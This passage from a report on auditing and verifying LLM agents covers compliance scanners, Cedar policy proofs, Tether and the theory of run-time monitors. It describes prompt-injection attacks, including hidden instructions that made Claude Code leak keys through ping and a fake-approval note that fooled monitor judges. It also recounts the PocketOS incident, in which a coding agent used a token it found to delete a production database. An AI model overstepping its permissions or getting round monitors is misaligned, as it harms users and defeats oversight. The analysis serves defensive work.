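Dai and colleagues recorded whether a safeguard was present, which they say doesn't show that it works. The counts could be wrong in either direction. Some of the 45 projects without a visible sandbox may run on a hosted service that provides one, and the sandbox setting in some of the other 103 may do very little. The team did not calculate how often reviewers agreed on the labels. The percentages probably give only a rough picture of popular open-source agents, many of them for coding, and a company's private purchasing agent could be quite different.

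A smaller audit, *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026), examined 50 GitHub repositories for rules on contributions made with AI and found a similar gap between documents and working arrangements. General governance files were widespread, but no repository had a project-wide arrangement connecting rules on AI contributions to the evidence contributors must supply and the checks maintainers make.

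### Detecting gaps from a questionnaire

Some compliance tools don't read the repository's code. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from the travel technology company Amadeus that looks for gaps in compliance with the EU's AI Act. It uses questionnaires in which an organisation describes its own practices, and a short profile of the AI system covering its type, its risk level and where the organisation uses it.

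The system has a list of 20 types of gap in accuracy, robustness, logging and human oversight. For each answer, it first searches for phrases that suggest a safeguard is in place, which normally rule out a gap. Words such as "roadmap" or "partially" cancel that effect, so "yes, on the roadmap for spring" still counts as a gap. It then searches for phrases that suggest something is missing. If no rule applies and the answer is ambiguous, a language model chooses from the list. Finally, a language model reads all the answers and removes any gap that another answer clearly contradicts.

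Driouich and colleagues tested it on 41 questionnaire items from nine AI systems, in which two experts had marked 37 gaps. It found 32 of the 37 gaps, a recall of 0.865. It also raised 8 false alarms, so its precision, the share of reported gaps that were real, was 0.80. Its F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.831, compared with 0.533 for the language model GPT-4o when given a few worked examples. With only 37 gaps, a handful of different answers would change these figures noticeably.

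The system scored higher where the criteria were exact. Its F1 score was 1.00 on log retention, where it compares the stated period with the Act's six months. The score was 0.68 on whether overseers have the knowledge they need, because organisations describe training in very different ways.

Even the perfect score is based only on what the company wrote. If the purchasing agent's owner writes that logs are kept for twelve months but the log store deletes entries after thirty days, the system will find no gap, though a scanner that reads the storage settings could easily find it. The final step might also remove a real gap because of one confident sentence elsewhere in the questionnaire. In early tests that step cut false positives from 69% to 12%, but at its most aggressive setting recall fell from 1.00 to 0.71. Driouich and colleagues recommend expert review of every result and warn against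 treating the output as a certificate.

### OpenSSF Scorecard and the trouble with a single score

Scorecard is a free tool from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) that grades a repository's security practices automatically. It predates most agents, so researchers have had time to ask whether a good grade goes with better security. As *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (2022) explains, the tool gives each of 18 practices a score *s* from 0 to 10 and a weight *w* of 10, 7.5, 5 or 2.5 according to risk. The overall score is the weighted average:

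*score = Σ(w × s) / Σw*

When the tool finds no conclusive evidence, it records −1 and leaves the practice out of the average. For example, a repository with a licence (score 10, weight 2.5) and no code review (score 0, weight 7.5) scores 2.5 on those two checks alone. If the code-review check is inconclusive instead, the same repository scores 10. The share of inconclusive checks also varies by project type, according to *Operationalizing Research Software for Supply Chain Security* (2026), so scores are hard to compare across types.

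Early evidence on the score's validity was discouraging. The 2022 study found that projects had about half a vulnerability more for each extra point they scored. *DCI* (2026) recounts a proposed explanation, that projects with better practices are more popular, so more people look for flaws in them.

Zahan and Williams (2025), in *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*, repeated the analysis on 146,951 JavaScript repositories, compared with 2,422 packages in the earlier work, and adjusted for size, age and popularity. This time, higher scores were associated with fewer open vulnerabilities and with faster updates of the libraries a project depends on. One method also associated higher scores with faster replacement of vulnerable libraries, but a comparison of similar repositories suggested slower replacement.

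This is a better result for Scorecard, but the link with vulnerabilities may exist partly because one of the 18 checks counts known vulnerabilities. That check is also crude. *OpenSSF Scorecard* (2022) points out that a project with one exploitable flaw scores 9, while a project with ten harmless flaws scores 0. A score of 10 means only that the public database lists no flaws for the project.

OpenSSF describes the checks as heuristics that produce false positives and false negatives, and suggests that users look at the specific facts they care about instead of the total score. This seems right for an agent, because its repository could score 7 and still lack the one check that keeps orders from bypassing the buyer.

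### Passing the scan without being safe

Once a scan affects whether an agent may go live, people have a reason to write files just to pass it. A page headed "Human oversight policy" is easy to add and may satisfy a tool that looks for one. Package rankings have a similar weakness. *SourceBroken* (Montaruli, Ponta and colleagues, 2025) examines SourceRank, a score for open-source packages that relies heavily on unverified details supplied by package authors. On 122,398 newly uploaded Python packages, SourceRank's best F1 score for separating malicious packages from harmless ones was 14.87%. Slow recording of removed packages was a large part of the reason, but the paper also shows that package authors can easily inflate most of the metrics, and warns of a "false sense of security".

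A rule can also be present but have no effect, without any intent to deceive. *AgentLens* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent in which a single argument in the code disables a protective check. In a subtler case from *NOMOS*, a rule depended on a field that the tool didn't have, so the rule could never apply. A static check found the mismatch and pointed the rule at a field that did exist. In the simulated workplace-chat tasks, successful attacks then fell from 15 of 105 to none. The share of legitimate tasks that the agent completed also fell, from 57.1% to 14.3%, so the rule was very restrictive once it worked.

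Scanners can themselves be configured to ignore problems. Agent Audit reads a settings file that can exclude folders, silence individual rules or hide findings that existed before a chosen date. Teams need something like this to keep old warnings manageable, but the file may sit in the same repository as the agent, where the engineers under review can edit it. An outside auditor would do better to run the scanner with separate settings and ask for a reason for each exclusion.

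Scanning is still useful, because a failed check is often much stronger evidence than a passed one. A working approval gate needs an approval function, but having the function doesn't guarantee that the gate works. If a scan finds no such function, there is no working gate, unless it is outside the repository, such as in the order service. A failure is also usually specific, such as a library version with a known flaw, a fourth host in the network rules, or a path from the repeat-order button to the order tool. An engineer can look at that path and decide within minutes whether it is real.

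Some facts about an agent are not in its repository. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of agents that run on a user's own machine, treats static rules as a first layer and proposes recording tool arguments, permission decisions and network destinations during representative runs. For the purchasing agent, these recordings could reveal an order that arrived by an undeclared route, even if the scan had shown that the gate was on every declared route.

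## Can a tool prove that permission limits hold?

A scanner can confirm that the figure 5,000 appears in the purchasing agent's files. If the company writes the limit in a suitable language, a tool can also prove that no request can bypass it.

Many applications keep their permission rules inside ordinary code. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, point out that it is easy to drop a "not" from such code, and that an auditor has to read the application to find out who may do what. Policy-as-code moves the rules into separate files, and the application asks a policy engine to decide on each request. Rego is a popular language for such rules. Cedar, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, restricts what authors can write so that tools can analyse it precisely. In Cedar, the purchasing agent's rules on vendors and large orders might look like this:

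```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"purchasing",
  action == Action::"sendOrder",
  resource in VendorList::"approved"
);

forbid (
  principal == Agent::"purchasing",
  action == Action::"sendOrder",
  resource
)
when { context.totalCents > 500000 && !context.buyerApproved };
```

The amounts are in cents because Cedar's basic numbers are whole numbers. The permit rule lets the agent order from vendors on the approved list, and the forbid rule blocks orders above 5,000 euros that no buyer has approved. Cedar denies any request that no permit rule covers, so an order to a vendor not on the list fails even though no rule forbids it. A forbid rule always overrides a permit rule, so an engineer who later adds a permit rule for repeat orders can't accidentally bypass the limit. When the engine denies a large order, the gate can hold it, send it to a buyer for approval and then resubmit the request.

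### What the solver's two answers mean

The company could try the policy on a few hundred sample orders, but it wants to know about all of them. Cedar's analysis tools translate the policy into a logical formula and pass it to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. Leaving out the agent's identity, the policy above becomes:

*allowed(r) ⇔ listed(r) ∧ ¬(total(r) > 5,000 ∧ ¬approved(r))*

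To find out whether the policy allows any order above 5,000 euros without approval, the tool asks the solver for an order *r* that satisfies:

*allowed(r) ∧ total(r) > 5,000 ∧ ¬approved(r)*

No such order exists, because the forbid rule excludes the combination in the last two conditions. The solver returns "unsatisfiable", which means no request breaks the limit, whatever the vendor or amount.

If an engineer adds "&& !context.urgent" to the forbid rule so that urgent repairs needn't wait for a buyer's approval, the solver returns "satisfiable" with an example, such as an urgent order for 5,000.01 euros to a listed vendor with no approval. The example shows the company that the limit has an exception, which it may have intended.

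AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes proofs that the translation is sound and complete. Soundness means that if the tool confirms a property, the property holds for every request. Completeness means that if the tool reports a violation, at least one real violation exists. The workflow-graph checker Agentproof offers only soundness, since it may report a path that no run would take. Completeness took extra work in Cedar. For example, the translation rules out cycles in which team A belongs to team B and team B belongs to team A, because a solver could otherwise report a violation that depends on one. The method always reaches an answer because Cedar has no general loops. On the policies that Cutler and colleagues tried, a question took 75.1 milliseconds on average, fast enough to repeat the check at every change.

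The solver can also compare two versions of a policy. In AWS's example, a photo-sharing application lets users view their own photos and any public ones. A developer splits this rule into three, one of which forbids access to private photos, so owners can no longer see their own private photos. The tool reports that the new version is less permissive, even though the two look equivalent. This check is useful for a company that has never written down exactly what it wants, because the old policy serves as the standard.

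### How much of Cedar is proved

A proof about a policy holds in practice only if the engine applies the policy correctly. Cutler and colleagues modeled Cedar in Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs. They proved that the engine denies every request that matches a forbid rule and allows a request only if it matches a permit rule. While working on the proofs, they found several bugs in the design.

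Applications run a separate engine written in Rust. Cutler and colleagues compare it with the Lean model by giving both the same randomly generated policies and requests, and this testing has found nearly two dozen bugs. Because the agreement between the engine and the model rests on tests, AWS slightly overstates it when it writes that the analysis results will exactly match how policies behave in production. The testing is still much better evidence than most companies have for their own permission code.

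Amazon applied the same approach earlier to the policies that control access to its cloud services. In *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, Backes, Bolignano and colleagues describe Zelkova, a tool that translates these policies into formulas and checks their properties. The problem is PSPACE-complete, so no known method is fast on every policy. But Zelkova can check whether a property holds for all requests, which pattern matching can't do, as All Things Distributed's *Proving security at scale with automated reasoning* (2019) explains.

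Defining a permission limit precisely can be harder than checking it. Customers wanted to know whether their data was public, so AWS needed a mathematical definition of "public". According to *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (2024), the definition depends on whether a policy grants access beyond a small set of trusted accounts, networks and users. Internet addresses complicated this definition, because a policy that lists a large office network looks public if every address counts as a separate party. *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* describes a different approach, which produces a short summary of who has access so that a person can judge whether it matches what the company intended.

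### When the proof applies to the deployed agent

The solver checks only the policy. Its result applies to the purchasing agent only if every order goes through the engine, the agent holds no credential that allows more than the policy does, the engine receives correct facts, and the policy matches what the company intended. The proof remains valid even if one of these conditions fails.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers, lists complete mediation among the established security principles that agents should follow. The purchasing agent would violate it if the order service still had an old interface for bulk orders that bypassed the policy engine. The solver reads only the policy, so it cannot find the old interface.

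An incident in April 2026 involved both this failure and an over-broad credential. A coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for rental businesses. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, which hosted the database. The agent was working on an unrelated task and decided that deletion was a reasonable step. It found an access token on the user's machine and used it to call Railway's deletion function directly. Railway later recovered the data.

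Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions for 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but the older route that the agent used deleted data immediately. An auditor who tested the dashboard would have found that the delay worked. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) reports that the company added the same delay to the older route after the incident.

The delay makes such a deletion reversible, but it doesn't change what the token allows. PocketOS's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the company had created the token for routine work on internet domains. Railway offered tokens limited to a single project, but this one gave access to everything in the account, and Abdelwahab concedes that the screens for creating tokens didn't make the difference obvious. The permission check worked as designed. A solver could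 have proved that nobody can delete a database without a token that covers it, and that remained true during the nine seconds the deletion took.

The relevant credentials are therefore all those the agent can reach, including any that nobody meant to give it. If a file inside the purchasing agent's container holds an administrator's key to the order service, the Cedar policy on the agent's own key offers almost no protection. Permissions that look harmless separately can also be dangerous together. For example, an agent that can't send large orders may be able to change the settings of another service that can. *Cloud Resource Protection via Automated Security Property Reasoning* notes that preventing this kind of escalation often requires analysis across several services, so a proof about one policy may miss it.

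The engine's decision also depends on the facts it receives. The policy above uses a total and a buyer's approval, and the gate's code has to supply both. If a supplier quotes 4,900 British pounds and the gate passes on 4,900 as though it were euros, the engine applies the policy correctly but allows an order that is over the limit.

A missing value can be worse than a wrong one because it can disable a prohibition. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that when a rule causes an error during a decision, the engine ignores that rule. Suppose a bug makes the gate leave out the field for the buyer's approval. For a small order this doesn't matter, because the engine never reads the field. For a large order, the forbid rule causes an error, so the engine ignores it and the permit rule lets the order go ahead. Cedar's validator checks policies against a schema, a file that lists the fields each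 request should have, but this helps only if the gate sends those fields. It is safer to require in the permit rule itself that the total is at most 5,000 euros or a buyer has approved, because an error then removes the permission instead of the prohibition.

Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *VeriWeave Govern*, propose stricter requirements for the facts themselves. Their system sits between an agent and its tools and can evaluate rules with Cedar or with OPA, an engine commonly used with Rego. Before it allows a consequential action, it checks for evidence of the required type, such as a change approval, and assesses whether that evidence is current, signed and free of contradictions. Several weak documents can't replace the one that the rule requires. If something is missing, the system refers the action to a person. The design depends on trustworthy sources of identity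 and evidence, so it solves only part of the problem.

Finally, the policy has to match what its author intended. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent needed a person's approval for many commands that could send data to unknown computers, but not for "ping", which checks whether another computer responds. An attacker hid instructions in a code file telling the agent to read secret keys and include them in the address it pinged. Looking up the address sent the keys to the attacker. A proof that every command outside the exempt list needs approval would have been correct, but it would not have helped because ping was on the list. The purchasing agent's split laptop orders are a milder case of the same problem.

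### Generating policies from prompts and tool descriptions

Writing these policies by hand is slow, and companies already have most of their rules in prose. Autoformalization automatically translates such prose into a formal language. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (June 2026), Mondl, Maisel and Brock use a language model to write Cedar rules from the agent's prompt, the descriptions of its tools and any written policies. Ordinary code first derives a schema from the tool descriptions, so any tool or field the model invents is caught.

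Two critics then check the rules and return the problems they find to the model, which tries again. The "hard" critic is Cedar's checking tools, and the "soft" critic is two language-model steps that judge the rules against a rubric. The two critics can establish very different things.

| Question about the generated rules | What answers it |
|---|---|
| Are they valid Cedar, with only fields that the schema contains? | Hard critic, exactly |
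| Is any rule empty of effect, or do the rules conflict so that nothing can satisfy them? | Hard critic, exactly |
| Do they mean the same as the original sentences? | Soft critic, as a language model's opinion |
| Will other software fill in the fields correctly? | Neither |
| Was the original policy a good one? | Neither |

Mondl and colleagues call the resulting policies formally verified. That is a fair description of their form, but a language model or a human reader still has to check whether they match the prose.

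The test used MedAgentBench, a set of tasks for agents that work with medical records. Other researchers had written an 88-rule safety policy for it and coded 23 of the rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues ran the full policy through their system, added some rules that another model had transcribed from the earlier team's software, and replayed recorded runs through the Cedar engine. In ordinary tasks where no violations of the 23 hand-coded rules remained, the Cedar rules still blocked 167 of 300 runs. Mondl and colleagues take this as evidence that their rules cover more of the policy.

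The results are much less informative about whether the rules are usable. Across the three versions of the agent, the engine blocked all 99 runs in which an agent under attack tried to write to a medical record, but it also blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which an agent on an ordinary task tried to. The rules that fired most often required the user's confirmation before any write. An agent can't stop to ask for confirmation in a recorded run, so a live agent would probably do better. Mondl and colleagues measured coverage, not usefulness, and they warn that developers may switch off a policy that is too strict.

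Their published rules also show how the translation can go wrong. The medical policy allows urgent priority ("stat") only when the user asks for it. According to a comment in the code, an earlier rule blocked urgent priority even when the user had asked for it. That rule was corrected, but one of the transcribed rules requires every stated priority to be "stat". Together, the two rules block any non-urgent request that states a priority, since "stat" breaks the corrected rule and any other value breaks the transcribed one. A check for contradictions would not flag this, because urgent requests still get through.

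Some of the fields also don't reliably show whether a rule's conditions are met. One rule requires the user to confirm a check for allergies before the agent prescribes a drug. Code outside Cedar marks this as done when an earlier message from the user contains a pattern of words such as "checked" or "reviewed", so "I haven't checked" might count as confirmation. The rule set also permits everything except the actions it specifically forbids, so it loses Cedar's protection against cases that nobody thought of. Four of the policy's eight sections have no Cedar rules because they concern matters such as how the agent reasons or presents itself.

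Given these problems, it seems best to treat a generated policy as a draft. A solver can help reviewers by producing sample requests that the draft allows or denies. A nurse or a buyer could judge these requests more easily than the code.

### Tether and proofs about whole runs

Cedar judges one request at a time, so rules that depend on earlier events need a system that records those events. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, November 2026) extends proof to such rules for agents that run commands on a computer. The tool runs each proposed command in a disposable copy of the file system, holds back network requests and observes what the command does. It then translates the effects into 11 kinds of abstract action, such as reading, copying or uploading a file. If the policy permits every action, Tether applies the changes. Otherwise, it discards them.

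The policy uses labels that mark a file as Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret, and also as Trusted or Untrusted. When the agent copies a file, the labels go with the contents, so a secret stays labeled Secret in the new file. The policy in the experiments had 24 rules: seven to protect secrets, six for system files, ten to prevent data from being sent out and one on administrator privileges.

With so many rules, a reader can easily miss a gap. Tether therefore lets the author state a safety query, which consists of the policy, a starting state *S₀* and a description of a bad state. The query is safe if no sequence of actions leads to the bad state:

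*Safe ⇔ for every sequence of actions a: ¬bad(exec(S₀, a))*

Here *exec* gives the state after the actions, with the policy in force. The sequences can be any length, so they can't all be tested, but a proof by induction covers them. Take the query that nothing labelled Secret ever enters the agent's working memory. Suppose this is true at some point in a run. Only reading from a file and receiving data from the network can add to the memory, and the policy denies both when the source is Secret. So it is still true after one more action, and therefore after any number of further actions.

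Sistla and colleagues proved seven such properties in Lean for the 24-rule policy. The others include that the agent can't gain administrator privileges once it has seen sensitive or untrusted data, that it can't change protected system files outside a list of exemptions, and that secret data never leaves the local machine. A language model searches for the proofs, but this doesn't make them less reliable, because Lean checks every step. A person still has to decide whether these are the right seven properties, which is easier than judging 24 rules and their exceptions.

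The proofs are about abstract actions, so they depend on Tether's translation of real commands into those actions. Sistla and colleagues call this translation the semantic contract, and they could only test it. They generated random chains of file operations to look for discrepancies, and had another agent try to get round the monitor. Early versions missed some tricks, such as giving a file a second name through a hard link. Over three versions, the attacking agent's success rate fell from 40% to zero. The guarantee also assumes that the operating system, the network proxy and several other components work correctly.

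On recorded runs from two coding benchmarks, Tether blocked all 344 attacks and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). These figures exclude runs with actions it couldn't observe or model, such as background processes and database queries. Sistla and colleagues also refined the policy on benchmark runs, so it would probably make more mistakes on unfamiliar work. Tether can't detect attacks that break no rule about files or networks, such as planting a flaw in code that the agent is allowed to edit, and better proofs about the policy wouldn't help.

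### Permissions that hold and permissions that are minimal

Operators often treat two claims about permissions as one. The first, that the agent cannot exceed its permissions, can be checked from the system's artifacts. A tool can prove properties of the policy and read the gate's code, the credentials and the network rules to establish that the policy covers every route. This work is demanding and relies partly on tests of ordinary software, but it doesn't require predicting what the model will do.

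The claim that an agent has only the permissions it needs, known as the principle of least privilege, is judgement-dependent. An agent whose policy permits everything can't exceed its permissions, but it may have permissions it doesn't need. Somebody has to know what the agent is for to judge which ones are unnecessary. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that this is harder for agents than for ordinary software. The developer of a phone app knows what the app does and can list its permissions in advance, whereas an agent's task changes with each request. When an employee only wants to know the price of a chair, the purchasing agent doesn't need permission to order anything. The company could issue a separate key for each task, but something would have to work out from the employee's message what the task requires.

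In the paper's summary of eleven real attacks on agents, six involved a failure of least privilege and three involved a failure of complete mediation. The researchers chose the attacks as representative examples, so the counts are only weak evidence that companies often grant agents too many permissions in the first place.

Tools can still supply evidence about parts of the claim. "The agent has used each of its permissions in the last 90 days" is artifact-checkable if the logs are complete. "The agent can do its usual work without permission to cancel orders" is test-dependent, since the company would have to remove the permission and run the agent. Neither result shows whether the agent should keep the permission. An agent that hasn't cancelled an order in 90 days may still need to cancel one quickly when a supplier goes bankrupt, and the company has to decide whether the agent or a buyer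 should do that.

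## Which rules can a monitor of the agent's actions enforce?

A run-time monitor is a program outside the model that checks each action the agent proposes and allows or blocks it. The purchasing agent's approval gate is a simple example. A company that has a monitor will probably want to add more rules, such as that the agent never emails personal data to a supplier, that suppliers confirm every payment, or that the agent doesn't give away its budget while negotiating. No monitor can fully enforce any of these three rules, however good its code is. Computer scientists worked out most of the reasons before language models existed.

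### Rules with a definite point of failure

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, considered monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor knows what has happened so far in the current run. It doesn't know what the program will do next, or what the program would have done with different inputs. Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose every violation shows up at some definite point in a single trace. (The term is technical and has little to do with whether breaking the rule is dangerous.)

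Write *σ* for a run, *σ[..i]* for its first *i* steps, and *P* for the set of runs that obey the rule. The rule is a safety property if:

*for every run σ not in P, there is an i such that σ[..i], followed by any continuation τ, is not in P*

The rule "pay only after approval" fits this definition. If the agent's twelfth step is a payment that nobody has approved, the first twelve steps already break the rule, and an approval at step thirteen can't change that. The monitor can enforce the rule by allowing the first eleven steps and stopping the agent before it makes the payment.

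A monitor can't enforce the rule "every payment eventually gets a confirmation." An unconfirmed payment may still be confirmed later, so the run hasn't definitely broken the rule at any step. If the monitor halts the agent after a payment, it cuts off runs in which the confirmation was on its way, but if it waits for the confirmation, it may wait forever.

The same reasoning applies to any rule that isn't a safety property. Such a rule forbids at least one run that has no definite point of failure, so each beginning of that run could still turn into an acceptable run. The monitor has to allow every beginning, and therefore allows the whole forbidden run.

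This reasoning assumes that the monitor should leave acceptable runs alone. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) calls this requirement "transparency" and uses "soundness" for the requirement that no forbidden run gets through. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a monitor that blocked every payment would satisfy both rules above. A vendor's claim that its monitor stops all violations is therefore of little use without a figure for how much legitimate work it also stops.

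Besides requiring that a rule be a safety property, Schneider assumes that the monitor sees every relevant action (complete mediation) and that the program can't tamper with the monitor. To enforce "send no messages after reading a file", engineers have to identify every way of sending a message, and Schneider warns that some may lie deep inside the system. The attack on Claude Code that smuggled out keys used "ping", which nobody had counted as a way to send data.

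Several recent systems apply these ideas to agents. *VIGIL* (2026) describes a monitor that checks rules about the order of events across a whole run, using one solver query per decision. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) includes a proof that every run that finishes normally under its system complies with the stated rules.

### Holding an action back

Halting the program is a crude way to enforce a rule. Ligatti and colleagues studied edit automata, monitors that can also hold back an action, release it later or insert one of their own. An edit automaton reports to the program that its action succeeded, but carries it out only once the whole sequence turns out to be acceptable. Databases handle transactions in much the same way.

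This extra power covers some rules that aren't safety properties. Suppose the purchasing agent handles one order at a time and must enter each order in the budget ledger, before or after sending it. An order without an entry isn't yet a violation, because the entry may come next, so a monitor that can only halt the agent can't enforce the rule. Holding each order until its entry exists does enforce it. Ligatti and colleagues show that this method works for "renewal properties", which are roughly rules that a run may break for a while as long as it keeps returning to compliance.

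A monitor can't hold a payment until the supplier confirms it, because the supplier won't confirm a payment it hasn't received. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge this limit and give email as an example, since a monitor can't pretend to send a message, wait for the reply and then decide whether to send the message.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) makes this limit part of a theory of monitors for agents. Ray's gate decides on each action before it takes effect and can't undo it afterwards. If a rule requires a confirmation after every payment, the gate has to allow the payment, because the confirmation may follow and blocking would spoil an acceptable run. If no confirmation follows, the money has gone and the rule is broken. An edit automaton could in theory enforce the rule by holding every payment until its confirmation arrived, so Ray's gates can enforce strictly fewer rules than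 edit automata.

How much a company loses in practice depends on which actions it can delay. A 48-hour delay on deletions, like the one Railway added after the PocketOS incident, gives people time to cancel a deletion. A bank transfer to a supplier usually allows no such delay.

### Events that a monitor can see but not prevent

The company could try to fix the confirmation rule by requiring the supplier to confirm every payment within 48 hours. The new rule is a safety property, because each violation now happens at a definite time. But when the 48 hours run out, there is no action for the monitor to block. Schneider had noticed that monitors cannot enforce some safety properties because they cannot stop time from passing.

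In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012) worked out exactly which rules a monitor can enforce. They divide events into those a monitor can prevent and those it can only observe, such as a tick of the clock. One of their examples forbids any login for three time units after a failed attempt. A monitor can enforce this rule because it can block the forbidden login, even though it can't prevent the failed attempt. Another example requires the system to answer each request with a delivery within three time units. The event that breaks this rule is a clock tick, which the monitor can't prevent, so it can only record the violation.

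A monitor can therefore enforce a rule only if it can block the event that completes each violation. Basin and colleagues show that if a finite-state machine can express the rule, a program can decide whether any monitor could enforce it, given a list of the events that can be blocked, though the calculation may be slow. They also prove that no program can always decide this for a richer class of rules. A company could use this check before promising an auditor that it "enforces" a rule, provided its list of blockable events is correct.

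Applied to the purchasing agent, these results give the following picture.

| Rule | Safety property? | What a monitor can do |
|---|---|---|
| No payment before a buyer's approval | Yes | Block the payment |
| No order to a vendor after its removal from the approved list | Yes | Block the order, though it can't prevent the removal |
| Each order has a ledger entry, made before or after the order | No | Hold the order until the entry exists |
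| The supplier confirms every payment within 48 hours | Yes | Report the missed deadline |
| The supplier eventually confirms every payment | No | List the payments still waiting |

Reporting a missed deadline is still useful, because a buyer can then call the supplier. A tool can check from the records whether past payments met the clause, even though no monitor could have enforced it.

### What the gate has to remember

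Ray's main theorem concerns gates that can look up, without error, every fact a rule mentions. Such a gate can enforce a rule exactly when two conditions hold: the rule is a safety property, and the gate's own memory is enough to tell an acceptable beginning of a run from an unacceptable one. (The theorem leaves out rules that no run could obey.)

To enforce a daily limit on payments to each vendor, a gate must keep a running total for each one in memory. The purchasing agent's gate checked each order separately and kept no totals, so it let through three laptop orders of 4,000 euros each. Ray's examples include a daily cap on transfers to any one recipient and a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws access. A gate can enforce both with a small amount of memory.

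More expressive rules can be harder to analyse. Ray proves that if rules may use two counters that go both up and down, no program can always determine whether a set of rules would ever block anything. The question becomes decidable if the counters only go up and each rule compares a counter with a fixed number. Most companies could probably accept these restrictions, since they still allow spending caps, quotas and rules such as "log in before reading".

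The gate's memory also has to contain the right events. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, wrote five general rules that require an earlier approval for risky actions such as deletions, payments and data exports. They replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo, a collection of attacks on agents, through an existing monitor. The rules flagged 70.1% of the 1,931 successful attacks, but also 29.3% of the 123 harmless runs. In the banking tasks, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs.

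The monitor flagged every risky action because the rules require an earlier approval and the recorded runs contain none, not because the rules were badly written. On another set of recorded attacks, three separately built monitors flagged the same 347 of 483 cases, so the choice of monitor made no difference there. Before buying a monitor for approval rules, an operator needs to check that the software records approvals.

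Attackers may also be able to write to the history that a monitor relies on. Kekatos and colleagues tested rules about where data, such as the recipient of a payment, had come from. By planting one line of text, an attacker could defeat a simple version of the check in 94 to 99% of the runs that it would otherwise have flagged. Tying the data to the specific lookup that produced it prevented this attack without adding false alarms. For the purchasing agent, this would mean accepting a bank account number only if the vendor register returned it. Finding the number earlier in the run would not be enough, because a supplier's catalogue could have put it there.

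### When the rule needs a judgement

Ray's theorem assumes that the gate can look up its facts without error. It can do this for an approved-vendor number, but not for whether an email "contains personal data", because a program may not be able to tell a name in a supplier's signature from a name in a list of employees' illnesses. The rule "send no personal data to recipients outside the approved list" is a safety property because any violation happens at a definite point, but the gate can enforce it only as well as personal data can be recognised.

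A language model usually acts as the judge and gives each proposed action a score. The gate blocks any action that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also blocks more harmless emails. Ray uses a classical result from statistics to show that, for any fixed information about the action, each rate of missed violations has a lowest possible rate of false blocks. No wrapper or committee of judges using the same information can do better. Additional information might help, such as whether an instruction came from the user or from a web page.

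An operator can use examples of known violations to set the threshold so that the expected share of violations missed stays below a chosen limit, as long as later violations resemble the examples. Ray tried this with 23 judges, which had to tell 35 attackers' instructions from 97 ordinary requests. With a 10% limit, one of the better judges, Google's Gemma-2-9B, missed 1% of the attacks but blocked 78% of the ordinary requests. With a 5% limit, every judge had to block everything. This is probably largely because there were few attack examples, and the method requires a more cautious threshold when it has fewer examples.

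An attack on the judge breaks the condition that later violations resemble the examples. Ray added a short note to the text the judges read, suggesting an administrator had already approved the request. At a fixed threshold, the share of missed attacks rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the eleven judges in this test.

Blocking also changes what the agent does next, so an operator can't predict a gate's effect from recordings made without it. Ray ran a small agent through 949 attack episodes with no gate and with each of two gates.

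| | No gate | Strict gate | Lighter gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 45 | 4 | 30 |
| Share of calls blocked | 0% | 78% | 12% |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 18.0% | 24.3% |

The strict gate clearly reduced successful attacks, but it also blocked most of what the agent tried to do. The lighter gate's improvement was small enough that it could be due to chance. In a separate comparison of the same 389 tasks, the strict gate prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 5 others succeeded only when it was on. The lighter gate prevented 29 attacks, but 22 others succeeded only when it was on.

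*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports a more extreme case from a single study of customer-service agents. Monitors blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The review describes run-time monitoring as the most mature way to enforce rules on agents, but with guarantees that cover only single steps or short stretches of a run.

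### C-Trace and four rules on personal data

The most detailed attempt to turn legal duties into rules for a monitor concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026), in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, built a system called C-Trace that records each message and tool call as an event. It labels the event with the kinds of personal data it carries, such as an email address or date of birth, and with the purposes it serves. The monitor then checks four rules, or predicates, at every event:

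| GDPR principle | What the monitor checks |
|---|---|
| Consent | Before the agent uses data for a purpose that needs consent, the trace contains a consent for that purpose |
| Purpose limitation | Every purpose is on the list the company declared |
| Data minimisation | A tool call carries only kinds of data that one of its purposes requires |
| Erasure | After a person asks for erasure, no later event discloses that person's identity |

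The erasure rule, for example, is:

*for all events i < j: if event i is an erasure request for person s, then event j does not disclose s*

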